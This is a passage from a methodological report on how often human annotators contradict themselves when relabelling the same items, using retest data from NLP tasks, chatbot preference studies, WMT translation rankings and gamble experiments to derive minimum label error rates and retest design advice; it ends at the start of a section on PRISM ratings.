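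Two of the tasks required social judgments, one about whether a text was offensive and the other about whether a text's sentiment was positive, negative or objective. The other two were linguistic. In the entailment task, raters decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the anaphora task, they decided whether an expression referred to something. For each task, the researchers chose 50 items on which the original annotators had disagreed a lot, and kept the original instructions. The second round was two weeks after the first.

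On average, raters gave the same label as before 74.2% of the time and agreed with each other 66.7% of the time. Self-agreement varied little between raters, ranging from 67.5% to 81.5%, so a few careless workers do not explain the average. An earlier study of hate speech, with a similar interval and workers from the same platform, found self-agreement of 74.5%.

The table converts these results to disagreement rates and adds the minimum error rates that follow if every item has one right label.

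| Task | Self-disagreement | Between-rater disagreement | Gap, in points | Minimum error from retest | Minimum error from rater pairs | Minimum error if all answers are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language (2 labels) | 25.6% | 31.7% | 6.1 | 12.8% | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Sentiment (3 labels) | 30.8% | 36.4% | 5.6 | 15.4% | 18.2% | 21.5% |
| Entailment (3 labels) | 27.4% | 41.4% | 14.0 | 13.7% | 20.7% | 24.9% |
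| Anaphora (2 labels) | 19.5% | 23.8% | 4.3 | 9.8% | 11.9% | 13.6% |
| Average | 25.8% | 33.3% | 7.5 | 12.9% | 16.7% | 19.9% |

The two columns before the last are half of the corresponding disagreement rates, so they don't depend on the number of labels. The last column does, because it uses the formula for independent answers to a task with K labels. To apply that formula to a group, we can treat the group as a single rater and have a randomly chosen member answer each time. Two answers come from the same person one time in 16, so the disagreement rate in the formula is 1/16 of the self-disagreement rate plus 15/16 of the between-rater disagreement rate.

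A weaker assumption than independence also gives a minimum error rate. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) assumes that an annotator is at least as likely to be right on items another annotator gets right as on items overall. This is plausible if some items are easier for everybody. The annotators' average accuracy is then at most the square root of their average agreement, counting each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. For 16 people who agree 66.7% of the time, the error rate is at least 17.1%, barely above the 16.7% minimum that holds without this assumption. With three people, the assumption would give a minimum of only 11.8%, so the 16.7% minimum would be more useful.

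By the variance identity, only 7.5 of the 33.3 percentage points of between-rater disagreement come from lasting differences between people. The remaining 25.8 points, more than three quarters of the total, match how often raters contradicted themselves. Someone who looked only at agreement between raters might have attributed all of the disagreement to differences of opinion. Raters may also have contradicted themselves less because they remembered their earlier answers, in which case lasting differences account for even less of the disagreement.

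The results do not support Abercrombie and colleagues' expectation that the social tasks would be more subjective, with people disagreeing with each other but sticking to their own views. Raters agreed with themselves most on anaphora and least on sentiment. The gap between how often raters disagreed with each other and how often they disagreed with themselves was largest on entailment, at more than twice the gap for offensive language. This may be because raters had different but fairly stable ideas of when one sentence follows from another.

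These estimates are rough because they come from 50 items per task and 16 people. The items were also unusually contentious, so an ordinary sample from the same datasets would probably produce less disagreement, both within and between raters.

### Subjective and ambiguous items

People can disagree about an item because they see it differently or because it is hard to interpret. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that comparing self-agreement with between-rater agreement could help distinguish these cases. In their scheme, an item is probably subjective if raters disagree with each other but repeat their own answers, and probably ambiguous or difficult if they also contradict themselves. The table gives their interpretation of each combination and its share of the study's items.

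| | Low between-rater agreement | High between-rater agreement |
|---|---|---|
| High self-agreement | Subjective, with varied perspectives (14.5%) | Straightforward, with good-quality labels (40.0%) |
| Low self-agreement | Ambiguous or difficult, or poorly labelled (36.5%) | Systematic errors or changing values (9.0%) |

The researchers expected few items in the bottom right, since people who keep changing their answers would agree with each other mostly by chance. More precisely, the variance identity implies that if answers are independent, raters cannot in the long run agree with each other more than they agree with themselves. Such items could still appear by chance in a small sample, or if an event changed everyone's views between the two rounds.

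To test the scheme, two postdoctoral researchers in language processing read the items and labelled each as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They settled disagreements by discussing them with one of the study's authors. If the scheme worked, each label would correspond to a different combination of self-agreement and between-rater agreement. The three groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.26), and Abercrombie and colleagues concluded that their experiments had failed to validate the scheme.

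However, the result is weak evidence against the scheme, because the two experts also often disagreed on the labels, and even a perfect measure of subjectivity would have trouble matching such labels. Before their discussions, the experts' kappa was 0.47 for entailment, 0.26 for offensive language, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02, barely above chance, for anaphora.

Each item's self-agreement was also estimated from only 16 comparisons, one for each person who labelled it twice. If an item's true rate were 75%, the observed rate would fall below 65% or above 85% almost 40% of the time. Errors this large exceed the average gap of 7.5 percentage points between the two kinds of agreement, so chance could have put many items in the wrong part of the table. The averages for whole tasks are more reliable because they pool 800 comparisons.

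## How a retest is designed

The design of a retest affects how often raters contradict themselves, and therefore the minimum error rate the results can establish. A good design lets raters forget their first answers, so that they don't repeat mistakes from memory. It also keeps the correct answers the same, so that when a rater gives two conflicting answers, at least one must be wrong.

### How long to wait

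Self-disagreement grew with the time between sessions in two studies that compared several intervals. Li, Ge and colleagues (2010), in *Enriching Word Alignment with Linguistic Tags*, tested how consistently annotators link the characters of Chinese sentences to the matching words in English translations. They compared two versions of the same annotator's work using the F-score, here the share of all links in both versions that have a counterpart in the other version. It was 98.15% after one week, 97.07% after two weeks and 94.51% after a month, so the share of links without a counterpart roughly tripled, from 1.9% to 5.5%. If a sentence has only one right alignment, each link without a counterpart means the annotator made a mistake, either by drawing it in one version or by leaving it out of the other.

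Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had crowd workers rate how positive or negative words and phrases were on a nine-point scale. Workers saw 180 of the terms twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. Their two ratings differed 37% of the time, and more often after longer gaps. Workers who took days to rate a term again may have differed from those who finished in one sitting, so the gap may not explain the whole increase.

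For *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) recruited 30 native German speakers who were fluent in English to label 96 texts as hateful or not hateful. Half the texts were in English and half in German. Participants labelled the texts again two to eight weeks later, with half the texts switched to the other language. The researchers also shuffled the response options and gave two groups of participants the texts in different orders. Of the 28 people who completed both rounds, 22 correctly labelled all the attention checks, which were clear examples of hate speech. On average, these 22 repeated their own label for 74.5% of texts. If each text had one right label, their self-disagreement rate of 25.5% implies that at least 12.8% of their labels were wrong.

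Individual self-agreement ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. The least consistent person changed their answer on four texts out of five, far more than random guessing would produce. They may have called almost everything hateful in one round and only the clearest cases hateful in the other, which would still have let them pass the attention checks.

Self-agreement did not decline further after two weeks. The researchers, who also cite the two earlier studies, suggest that a two-week gap may be long enough. The evidence for this is weak because the comparison included only 22 people, the gaps in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's study lasted a few days at most, and the largest increase in Li and colleagues' data came between two weeks and a month.

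A long gap does no harm to the bound if the right answer is fixed, but it gives preferences more time to change.

Most published retests use gaps much shorter than two weeks. Of the 56 papers that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed, 15 give too little information to work out the interval, and most of the others repeated items in the same session. The longest gap was a year. Many published self-agreement rates are therefore probably higher than they would have been after a two-week gap.

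### Duplicates within a session

A project can mix unmarked duplicates into raters' ordinary work instead of inviting them back. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, analysed more than 1.6 million tweets that 83 native speakers of 13 languages had labelled as negative, neutral or positive. About 15% of the tweets were labelled twice, either by the same person or by two different people. Self-agreement in the Spanish data was so low that the researchers called the labelling of over 250,000 tweets largely a waste of effort. They recommend checking self-agreement regularly during the work, while a project can still replace an unreliable annotator.

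Duplicates within a session are easy to collect, and raters don't have to return for a second one. But raters are more likely to remember their first answers, which lowers the disagreement rate and therefore the minimum error rate estimated from it. Spacing the duplicates far apart reduces this effect. The labelling software also needs to keep raters from seeing or scrolling back to their first answers. Otherwise they may simply repeat them, and disagreement could fall to almost nothing.

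In *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020), Amidei follows Krippendorff in raising a different objection. Repeats make the job longer, and tired raters may become careless or relax their standards, so they disagree more with their own earlier labels. These extra conflicts reflect real mistakes, so the bound remains valid for the labels in the test, but it may overstate the error rate in ordinary work.

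### What to change and what to keep fixed

In pairwise comparisons, a retest can swap the left and right responses, as in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. If raters favour one side, swapping increases disagreement between their first and second judgments, and it can reveal mistakes that an exact repeat would miss.

Suppose that on 20% of pairs a rater picks the left-hand response without reading, and answers the rest correctly. If the better response is on the left half the time, 10% of the rater's labels are wrong. Repeating the pairs in the same order produces no conflicts. If the order is reversed, the rater's two labels conflict on every unread pair, so the self-disagreement rate is 20%. The lower bound on the error rate is half that, 10%, which equals the true error rate. The bound stays valid because swapping the responses does not change which is better.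 If a project reverses only half the pairs, chosen at random, it can also estimate how much of the disagreement comes from position.

The instructions should stay the same in both rounds. If a project decides between rounds that an exaggerated claim counts as a factual error, a careful rater will change some labels from "no error" to "error" and be right both times. Disagreement will rise, but a conflict between a rater's two labels will no longer prove that one of them is wrong.

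Changing the wording of an item carries a similar risk. In the hate-speech study, translation could have changed what a text conveyed, and the researchers expected people to be less consistent when the language changed. But participants contradicted themselves on 23.1% of texts that switched language and 27.7% of those that did not. The switch does not seem to have inflated the overall rate of self-contradiction, although the researchers suspect their sample was too small to isolate the effect of language.

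Pay, time limits and workload should also match those of the original work. The d/2 bound applies to the average error rate over both rounds. It applies to the original labels by themselves only if raters were no more accurate in the first round, an assumption that is harder to defend if they rushed through the second.

### Which items to repeat

Retesting only difficult items raises disagreement and therefore the minimum error rate, but that minimum applies only to those items. Suppose 20% of the items in a dataset are hard, with a self-disagreement rate of 40%, and the other 80% are easy, with a rate of 5%. A retest of the hard items alone would show that at least 20% of the labels on those items are wrong. A random sample of the whole dataset would have an expected self-disagreement rate of 12%, which gives a minimum error rate of 6%.

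Retesting only hard items still gives a minimum error rate for the whole dataset. If hard items make up 20% of the dataset and at least 20% of their labels are wrong, the overall error rate is at least 4%, even if every other label is right. Researchers who are mainly interested in hard items can repeat more of them, provided they also repeat some easy ones and weight each group by its share of the dataset.

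### Duplicates that nobody planned

Some datasets contain repeated items by accident. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, found thousands in data from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which evaluates search systems. TREC's assessors decide whether documents are relevant to a topic, and the same assessor normally judges all the documents for that topic. News agencies had sent out some stories more than once, and some web pages had copies on other sites, so assessors sometimes judged nearly the same text twice.

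The researchers found the duplicate pairs automatically by comparing the words in the documents. They counted a pair only if the assessor had judged at least one of the two documents relevant. The table gives the results for two labels, relevant and not relevant. The stored files preserve the order of judging, so the number of documents between the duplicates roughly measures the time between the two judgments.

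| Collection | Duplicate pairs | Conflicting labels | Average distance if labels match | Average distance if labels conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, TREC 1–3 | 809 | 15% | 64 documents | 79 documents |
| News, TREC 6 | 273 | 16% | 32 | 133 |
| News, TREC 7–8 | 379 | 19% | 61 | 83 |
| Web pages (wt10g) | 1,706 | 17% | 207 | 457 |
| Web pages (gov2) | 12,484 | 19% | 131 | 213 |

Halving the conflict rates gives minimum error rates of roughly 7% to 9% for the labels on these pairs. The rates would have been lower if the researchers had included pairs that the assessor judged irrelevant both times, since those can only add matches. A few of the pairs were also not true duplicates. The researchers manually checked 58 documents from wt10g and rejected two, about 3%. Even if every false duplicate had produced a conflict, removing them would lower the conflict rate for that collection only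 from 17% to about 14%.

Conflicting pairs were further apart than matching ones in all five collections, and the difference was statistically significant in three (TREC 6 and the two web collections). *Relatively Relevant* (Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin, 2010), an earlier paper on the same kind of data, argued that random slips would be equally common at any distance and concluded that assessors' standards of relevance shift over time. But fading memory could produce the same pattern, because an assessor who recalls a recent answer is likely to repeat it.

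Scholer and colleagues found some evidence that reminders improve consistency. Assessors judged duplicate documents more consistently when they had seen similar documents in between, especially shortly before the second duplicate.

Memory also complicates Scholer and colleagues' comparison of two ways of collecting judgments. When assessors used their own searches to find relevant documents, 8% of duplicate pairs had conflicting labels, compared with 16% under TREC's usual procedure for the same topics. The researchers suggest that the search method may be more accurate, but search results tend to place similar documents close together, so assessors may have remembered their first answers.

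The data also give a reason to shuffle items between rounds. In gov2, assessors judged 20% of documents relevant overall, but 42% of those that came immediately after a relevant one. Clustering of relevant documents may explain part of this difference, but a separate test on duplicates also suggested that assessors tended to repeat their previous label. If a retest keeps the original order, the same neighbouring item may push the rater toward the same mistake twice. Shuffling makes this less likely, which raises disagreement and brings the minimum error rate inferred from it closer to the true rate.

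### Cycles in pairwise choices

Pairwise labels can reveal inconsistency even if no pair appears twice. Suppose a rater prefers response A to B, B to C and C to A. If the three have a true order, at least one of these choices was a mistake. Amidei proposes using such cycles to measure a rater's consistency without a second round of labeling, though the proposal is theoretical and includes no data from real annotators.

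If a project checks separate sets of three responses and finds cycles in a share c of them, at least c/3 of the labels are wrong, because each cycle contains at least one mistake among three labels. This is usually a weak minimum. Suppose the true order is A, B, C. A single wrong choice between A and C creates a cycle, but a single wrong choice between A and B only produces the consistent order B, A, C. If each choice has an independent probability e of being wrong, the probability of a cycle is

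e(1 − e)²  + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

The first term is the probability of a mistake only between A and C, and the second is the probability of mistakes on both of the other pairs. Their sum is half the probability that a rater who sees one pair twice gives conflicting answers. If the rater has a 20% chance of error, cycles appear in 16% of sets, which implies an error rate of at least 5.3%. A retest would imply a rate of at least 16%. Cycles may be even rarer in practice, since A and C are furthest apart and probably the easiest to compare.

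Amidei considers the method unsuitable when raters must choose a winner, because random choices would then be free of cycles 75% of the time. When ties are allowed, random answers pass the corresponding test 48% of the time. The higher chance rate is a problem for a chance-corrected score such as kappa, but not for a minimum error rate. Ties make the minimum harder to establish. A rater may reasonably call A and B "about the same", and B and C too, but still prefer A to C because two small differences add up to a noticeable one.

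Cycles can reveal some mistakes that a retest cannot. If a rater prefers A to B and B to C but chooses C over A every time, repeating the last pair produces no conflict, even though the three choices are inconsistent. However, a rater who always prefers the longer response will never produce a cycle, because ranking by length is consistent.

The method also works only if the items have a single order. An evaluator might prefer A to B and B to C for grammar, then C to A for fluency. Amidei therefore considers such cycles less informative when the criterion is broad, such as overall quality. Broad criteria are common in comparisons of chatbot responses.

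### How many repeats are enough

Suppose raters label 200 randomly chosen items a second time and contradict themselves on 40 of them. The self-disagreement rate is 20%, and if the repeats are independent, its 95% confidence interval is about

±1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 200) = ±5.5 percentage points.

At least 10% of the 400 labels in the retest are wrong, and this minimum has no sampling error because it covers only those labels. For the wider set of items, the minimum is uncertain and lies between about 7% and 13%. Halving the margin of error would take 800 repeats.

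The interval is wider if only a few people supply the repeats, because some raters are more consistent than others. Suppose raters' true self-disagreement rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 200 repeats, the margin is about ±6 points if 50 raters each repeat four items, and about ±8 if ten raters each repeat 20. The second margin is somewhat wider if the variation between raters has to be estimated from those ten people. A standard deviation of 10 points is not extreme, since individual self-agreement in the hate-speech study had one of 15.7 points. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people supplied all 75 repeats, although 87 contributed to the main set of preferences.

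Mozetič and colleagues estimated their confidence intervals by bootstrapping, or recalculating a result on many random resamples of the data. When each rater supplies several repeats, the resampling should draw raters with all their repeats, rather than individual items, so that the interval reflects differences between raters.

A sample of repeated items that is large enough to measure the whole group's consistency may be too small to judge individual raters. With 20 repeats and a self-disagreement rate of 20%, the margin of error for one rater is about ±18 percentage points. Identifying unreliable raters requires many more repeats from each of them.

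### A minimal protocol

A labelling team could run a basic retest as follows.

1. Choose 200 labelled items at random, spread over as many raters as possible. Fifty raters with four items each would be enough.
2. Wait two weeks, then send each item back to the person who first labelled it. Mix the repeats with new items and hide the earlier answers.
3. Keep the instructions, label options, pay and time limits the same. Shuffle the items, and for pairwise comparisons swap left and right on a random half.
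4. Add a few items with obvious answers to check that raters are paying attention. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* used pairs of identical responses, and all 16 judgments of these in the first round received the top similarity score.
5. Count the items with conflicting labels and divide by twice the number of repeated items. Publish this minimum with a table of first and second labels, the interval between rounds, the number of raters and a confidence interval based on resampling raters.

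If raters cannot return after two weeks, the team can place the duplicates as far apart as possible within the original job, though this will probably give a lower estimate of the minimum error rate.

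## Self-disagreement in pairwise preference labels

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports how consistency on retest varied with the strength of the first preference. Few other retests of preferences between chatbot responses seem to have been published. Larger sets of repeated comparisons come from machine translation, where judges ranked the same translations more than once, and from economics, where people chose repeatedly between the same gambles.

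### Choosing twice between chatbot responses

The table divides the memory study's 75 repeated pairs by the strength of the first preference. The last column assumes that each pair had one right answer, possibly "about the same", on both days.

| First answer | Pairs repeated | Same response preferred again | Self-disagreement | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 46 | 34 (73.9%) | 26.1% | 13.0% |
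| Slightly better | 29 | 17 (58.6%) | 41.4% | 20.7% |
| All | 75 | 51 (68.0%) | 32.0% | 16.0% |

The researchers counted an answer as consistent only if the participant preferred the same response in both sessions. A move to "about the same" therefore seems to count as a change, and the published counts combine these moves with switches to the other response. The difference matters for training because a switch reverses the reported preference, while a move to "about the same" removes it.

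The scale itself may produce part of the gap in consistency between strong and weak preferences. A one-step shift from "A slightly better" can land on "about the same", which counts as a change, while a one-step shift from "A much better" lands on "A slightly better", which doesn't. Participants who waver equally on every pair could therefore look less reliable on the weak ones.

The retest included only pairs that were first labeled with a preference for one response. It therefore does not measure how stable "about the same" judgments are, and these made up 148 of the 821 judgments in the main dataset.

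The formula for three labels, which gave an overall minimum of 18.6%, doesn't apply to strong and weak preferences separately. It requires the same chances of error in both sessions, and sorting pairs by the first answer breaks this condition. A pair is more likely to end up in the "much better" group if the participant happened to overstate the preference on the first day. The d/2 bound doesn't require equal chances of error.

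The gap of 15 percentage points between strong and weak preferences has a 95% interval of about −7 to 37 points, so this retest alone is not enough to establish that strong preferences are more stable.

### Discarding the weak preferences

The researchers nevertheless dropped weak preferences because of their low consistency. Participants had preferred one response to the other in 673 of the main judgments, but the researchers trained and tested their reward model on only the 291 with a clear preference.

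Excluding weak preferences probably removed many unstable labels, but also many stable ones. If the retest rates hold for the whole dataset, participants would have repeated 58.6% of their weak preferences. The model's accuracy of 72.8% applies only to pairs on which the user felt strongly, which are probably the easiest to predict.

Strong preferences made up 61% of the repeated pairs but 43% of the 673 judgments in the main dataset. Weighting the self-agreement rates for strong and weaker preferences by their shares of the main dataset lowers overall self-agreement from 68.0% to 65.2%. The 68.0% figure therefore slightly overstates how consistent the full set of preferences would have been.

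The paper also describes the model's accuracy as approaching the 73.9% consistency of strong preferences. Accuracy can exceed self-agreement, so this does not show that the model has almost no room to improve. Suppose participants choose the response they truly prefer 85% of the time, and their answers on different days are independent. They would agree with themselves on 74.5% of pairs (0.85² + 0.15²), but a model that always predicted the true preference would match 85% of their labels. The retest produces more conflicts because it compares two imperfect answers, rather than an imperfect answer with a perfect prediction.

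The 73.9% is itself a rough estimate, since it comes from 46 pairs and has a 95% interval from about 60% to 84%.

### Ranking the same translations

WMT, an annual machine translation workshop that later became a conference, has a much longer record of repeated comparisons. Its organisers run a competition between translation systems and use human judges to rank them. In the format they used for many years, a judge saw a source sentence, a human reference translation and the outputs of up to five systems, then ranked the outputs from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), with ties allowed. *Findings of the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers converted each ranking of five into ten pairwise comparisons, keeping only whether one translation ranked above, below or level with another.

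The organisers mixed the repeats into the judges' ordinary work. In 2008, for example, they repeated 10% of the items each judge saw. In later years, the repeats could be spread very unevenly among judges. *Re-assessing the WMT2013 Human Evaluation with Professional Translators Trainees* (Vela and van Genabith, 2015) found that of the 38 researchers who judged English-to-German translations in 2013, only 12 ranked any sentence more than once. Those 12 repeated between 3 and 240 sentences each, so a few people could dominate the published self-agreement score.

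The WMT data for 2016 include raw counts for 12 language pairs, with each translation direction counted separately. Judges compared two translations and decided whether the first was better, the second was better, or they tied. They gave the same verdict both times on 4,519 of 6,712 repeated comparisons, or 67.3%. If each comparison had one right verdict, the self-disagreement rate of 32.7% implies an error rate of at least 16.3% on these comparisons. The organisers merged identical translations before calculating agreement, because counting them as ties would have made judges look more consistent.

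Self-agreement ranged from 57.4% for English into Turkish to 79.0% for English into Finnish. English into Czech accounted for 44% of the repeats and had a below-average rate of 63.5%. Weighting every language pair equally raises average self-agreement to 70.0%.

Some of these rates are less precise than the number of comparisons suggests. The 63 repeated comparisons for Turkish into English could come from as few as seven repeated rankings, because one ranking of five translations yields up to ten comparisons. A judge who misplaces one of the five can change four comparisons at once.

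In most years, the organisers published kappa instead of raw agreement. The next table gives the range across language pairs and the averages for seven campaigns.

| Campaign | Self-agreement kappa, range | Self-agreement kappa, mean | Between-rater kappa, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.560–0.722 | 0.654 | 0.494 |
| 2011 | 0.524–0.673 | 0.583 | 0.395 |
| 2012 | 0.360–0.454 | 0.407 | 0.330 |
| 2013 | 0.290–0.578 | 0.479 | 0.260 |
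| 2014 | 0.344–0.629 | 0.522 | 0.367 |
| 2015 | 0.426–0.801 | 0.595 | 0.405 |
| 2016 | 0.352–0.621 | 0.529 | 0.357 |

On average, judges agreed with themselves more than with each other in every campaign. The same was true of every language pair except German into English in 2014, where the self-agreement kappa was 0.344 and the between-rater kappa was 0.368. The following year, self-agreement for that pair was 0.801, the highest in the table. Swings this large suggest that individual scores depend heavily on which judges and sentences happened to supply the repeats.

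In the raw counts for 2016, averaged over the 12 language pairs, judges disagreed with each other on 41.1% of comparisons and with themselves on 30.0%. By the variance identity, inconsistency accounts for 30.0 points of the disagreement between judges, and lasting differences between them account for the other 11.1, or about a quarter of the total. Lasting differences account for less than that if judges remembered their first rankings.

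### Differences between judges

The lowest score in the table, 0.290 for English into Czech in 2013, combines researchers with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Bojar and colleagues report a self-agreement kappa of 0.547 for the researchers and 0.242 for the paid workers. Researchers were more consistent in seven of the eight language pairs that year, though in some the difference was tiny. The exception was Russian into English, where the paid workers scored 0.477 and the researchers 0.363. The organisers used only researchers and trusted colleagues in 2014, mainly because the paid workers had agreed with each other much less on some language pairs.

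Vela and van Genabith tested whether people with training in translation would be more consistent than the researchers. In a pilot study, 25 translation students and a lecturer received the same 200 English sentences with German translations, including 20 repeats. Seventeen of them ranked enough sentences to see some of the repeats. Their raw self-agreement ranged from 52% to 100% and averaged 79.9%.

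The paper reports an average kappa of 0.745 for the translation trainees, compared with 0.649 for the researchers in 2013, but this overstates the difference. With three possible verdicts, two random answers must match at least a third of the time, yet the paper lists a lower chance rate for 10 of the 17 trainees. The least consistent trainee has a listed chance rate of 9.5% and a kappa of 0.469. At the minimum chance rate of one third, that trainee's kappa would be 0.28, and the group's average could be no higher than 0.70. The trainees may still have been more consistent than the researchers, but by at most about 0.05 in kappa.

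### Easy and difficult comparisons

In the 2010 campaign, the organisers hid the human reference translation among the machine outputs to help detect judges who clicked at random. These comparisons were usually easy, and judges ranked the reference at least as high as the machine translation 96% of the time, averaged over the language pairs.

*A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) reports self-agreement with and without the references. Removing them lowered kappa from 0.633 to 0.601. Since this version of kappa sets chance agreement at one third, these scores correspond to self-disagreement rates of 24.5% and 26.6%.

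The change looks small because only about 11% of all comparisons included a human reference translation. If the proportion was the same among the repeated comparisons, judges contradicted themselves on roughly 7% of comparisons with a reference and 27% of comparisons between two machine translations.

The organisers dropped references from the comparisons in 2012, and average self-agreement fell from 0.583 to 0.407. Bojar and colleagues think the references probably inflated the 2011 agreement scores. But removing them from the 2010 data lowered kappa by only 0.03, so most of the 2012 fall probably had other causes, such as different judges or systems of more similar quality.

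The 2016 results for Czech fit the same pattern. Self-agreement fell from 0.584 to 0.438 for translation into Czech and from 0.694 to 0.504 for translation into English. Both tasks included a group of systems of very similar quality, which the organisers noted made the ranking harder. They had also recruited many more judges for these tasks, so the systems' similarity may not explain the whole fall.

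The length of the text may also affect how often judges agree with themselves. In 2008, judges ranked translations of whole sentences and of short phrases within them. They gave the same verdict on 69.1% of repeated sentence comparisons and 82.5% of repeated phrase comparisons. Judges have fewer strengths and weaknesses to weigh in a phrase. But the organisers warned that the way they selected phrases might have contributed to the higher agreement.

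### Repeated choices between gambles

Economists and psychologists have studied inconsistent choices since at least the early 1950s. In a typical experiment, people choose between two gambles, such as a guaranteed $10 and a 50% chance of $25, and later answer the same question again. In 1969, Amos Tversky published an experiment in which people saw ten pairs of gambles 20 times each, with other questions in between. Many gave different answers to the same question. Colin Camerer (1989), Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (1989), and John Hey and Chris Orme (1994) also found that people often reversed their choices.

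In these experiments, people contradicted themselves even when the options were short and completely specified, which makes it harder to blame inconsistency on the complexity of language. A gamble can consist of two or three numbers, while a rater comparing chatbot responses may have to weigh accuracy, tone and length over several paragraphs.

One common explanation for self-disagreement is that people compare the values of the two options with random error. This error rarely changes the choice when one option is much better, but it can easily reverse the choice when the two are close. The standard formula for training reward models has the same structure. The table shows how often, under that formula, a person would contradict themselves if their repeated answers were independent.

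| Difference between scores | Chance of choosing the higher-scoring response | Self-disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.41 | 60% | 48% |
| 1.10 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 2.20 | 90% | 18% |
| 2.94 | 95% | 9.5% |
| 4.60 | 99% | 2% |

Self-disagreement falls only slightly as a rater goes from no preference to a weak one. Someone who favours one response 60% of the time contradicts themselves almost as often as someone who guesses, so the two would be hard to tell apart in a small retest. Most of the fall comes as preferences go from moderate to strong.

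The formula is an approximation for real people. Two gambles with the same average payout may be an easy choice for someone who dislikes risk, and two chatbot responses of equal overall quality may be an easy choice for someone who cares mainly about brevity. The difficulty of a choice depends on how close the options seem to the person choosing, which an outside measure of quality may not capture.

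### Why the average depends on the pairs

The mix of close and clear pairs affects average self-disagreement in the same way as the mix of hard and easy items. Suppose a rater chooses the better response 60% of the time on close pairs and 95% of the time on clear ones. Average self-disagreement is then 17.2% when a fifth of the pairs are close and 40.3% when four fifths are, although the rater is equally careful in both cases.

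A self-disagreement rate from one project may be a poor guide to the rate in another, even if both use the same raters and instructions. For the memory study, a language model screened 100 candidate pairs per participant and kept the 15 whose responses differed most because of the participant's stored information. Participants might have contradicted themselves more often on an unscreened sample, which would have included more pairs of similar responses.

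The mix of pairs can also change during a project. Developers who compare a weak system with a strong one will probably collect many clear preferences. If they later compare two versions of the strong system, more pairs may be close, and self-disagreement can rise even if the raters' work is as good as before. A reversal between nearly equal responses is a mistake only if one of them is actually better.

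Reporting self-disagreement separately for strong and weak preferences makes it easier to apply retest results to a dataset with a different mix of the two. In the memory study, the rate was 26.1% for strong preferences and 41.4% for weak ones. If those rates stayed the same, overall self-disagreement would be 27.6% in a dataset where 90% of first preferences are strong, and 39.9% in one where only 10% are. The rates may not hold in a new dataset, because one group of raters may use "much better" for differences that another group would call slight.

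## Self-disagreement in graded ratings

In graded ratings, the size of a change is more informative than the number of changed answers, because even a careful rater will seldom put a 0-to-100 slider in exactly the same place twice. If a rater scores a response 60 on one day and 80 on another, and the response has one right score, the two errors must add up to at least 20 points.

### Bounds on the size of errors

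Let x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> be a rater's two scores for an item, and let t be its right score. The errors are e<sub>1</sub> = x<sub>1</sub> − t and e<sub>2</sub> = x<sub>2</sub> − t, so the change in score equals e<sub>1</sub> − e<sub>2</sub>. Its size cannot exceed the sizes of the two errors added together. Averaging over all items and both rounds gives

mean absolute error ≥ ½ × mean absolute change.

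In the example, the average error is 10 points if the right score is anywhere from 60 to 80. If the right score is 90, the errors are 30 and 10 points, and the average is 20.

Many statistical methods use squared errors, which give large mistakes more weight. For any two scores,

(e<sub>1</sub>² + e<sub>2</sub>²)/2 = (e<sub>1</sub> − e<sub>2</sub>)²/2 + e<sub>1</sub>e<sub>2</sub>.

The mean squared error is therefore half the mean squared change plus the average product of the two errors. With two labels coded as 0 and 1, this is the earlier identity ε = d/2 + b, because the product is 1 if the rater is wrong both times and 0 otherwise. On a graded scale, the product is negative if one score is too high and the other too low. For a given change, the squared error is smallest when the right score is halfway between the two, so

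mean squared error ≥ ¼ × mean squared change.

A rater who is 10 points too generous in the first round and 10 points too harsh in the second reaches this minimum. Every score changes by 20 points, so the mean squared change is 400 and the mean squared error is 100.

The minimum doubles if the errors in the two rounds are uncorrelated apart from a constant bias. Suppose a rater adds the same b points to every score, and the remaining error in one round does not predict the remaining error in the other. The product of the errors then averages b², which cannot be negative, so

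mean squared error ≥ ½ × mean squared change.

This last bound holds for long-run averages, whereas the other two hold for any set of scores. A retest does not measure the bias. If the random part of the error has a standard deviation of 10 points and the bias is 15, the mean squared change is 200, which gives a minimum mean squared error of 100, but the actual mean squared error is 325.

### The standard error of measurement

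Researchers often summarise a retest of scores by the correlation between the two rounds, r, which they call retest reliability. The standard error of measurement converts it into points on the scale:

SEM = SD√(1 − r),

where SD is the standard deviation of the scores across items. With an SD of 20 points and a reliability of 0.75, the SEM is 10 points.

If both rounds have the same mean and standard deviation, the mean squared change is 2SD²(1 − r), which is twice the SEM squared. If the errors are also uncorrelated between rounds, apart from a constant bias, the typical error, measured as the root mean squared error, is at least the SEM. If the errors may be correlated, it is at least SEM/√2, or 7.1 points in the example.

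Reliability depends on the items as well as the rater. Suppose the same rater, still with a random error of 10 points, scores responses of more similar quality, and the SD of the scores falls to 12.5. Reliability drops from 0.75 to 0.36, but the SEM is still 10. Two projects can therefore report very different reliabilities even if their raters are equally precise.

A correlation also doesn't detect shifts that affect every score equally. If a rater scores everything 10 points lower the second time, r is 1 and the SEM is zero, although the average error must be at least 5 points. A project that reports r should also report the average size of the changes.

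### Repeated ratings in PRISM

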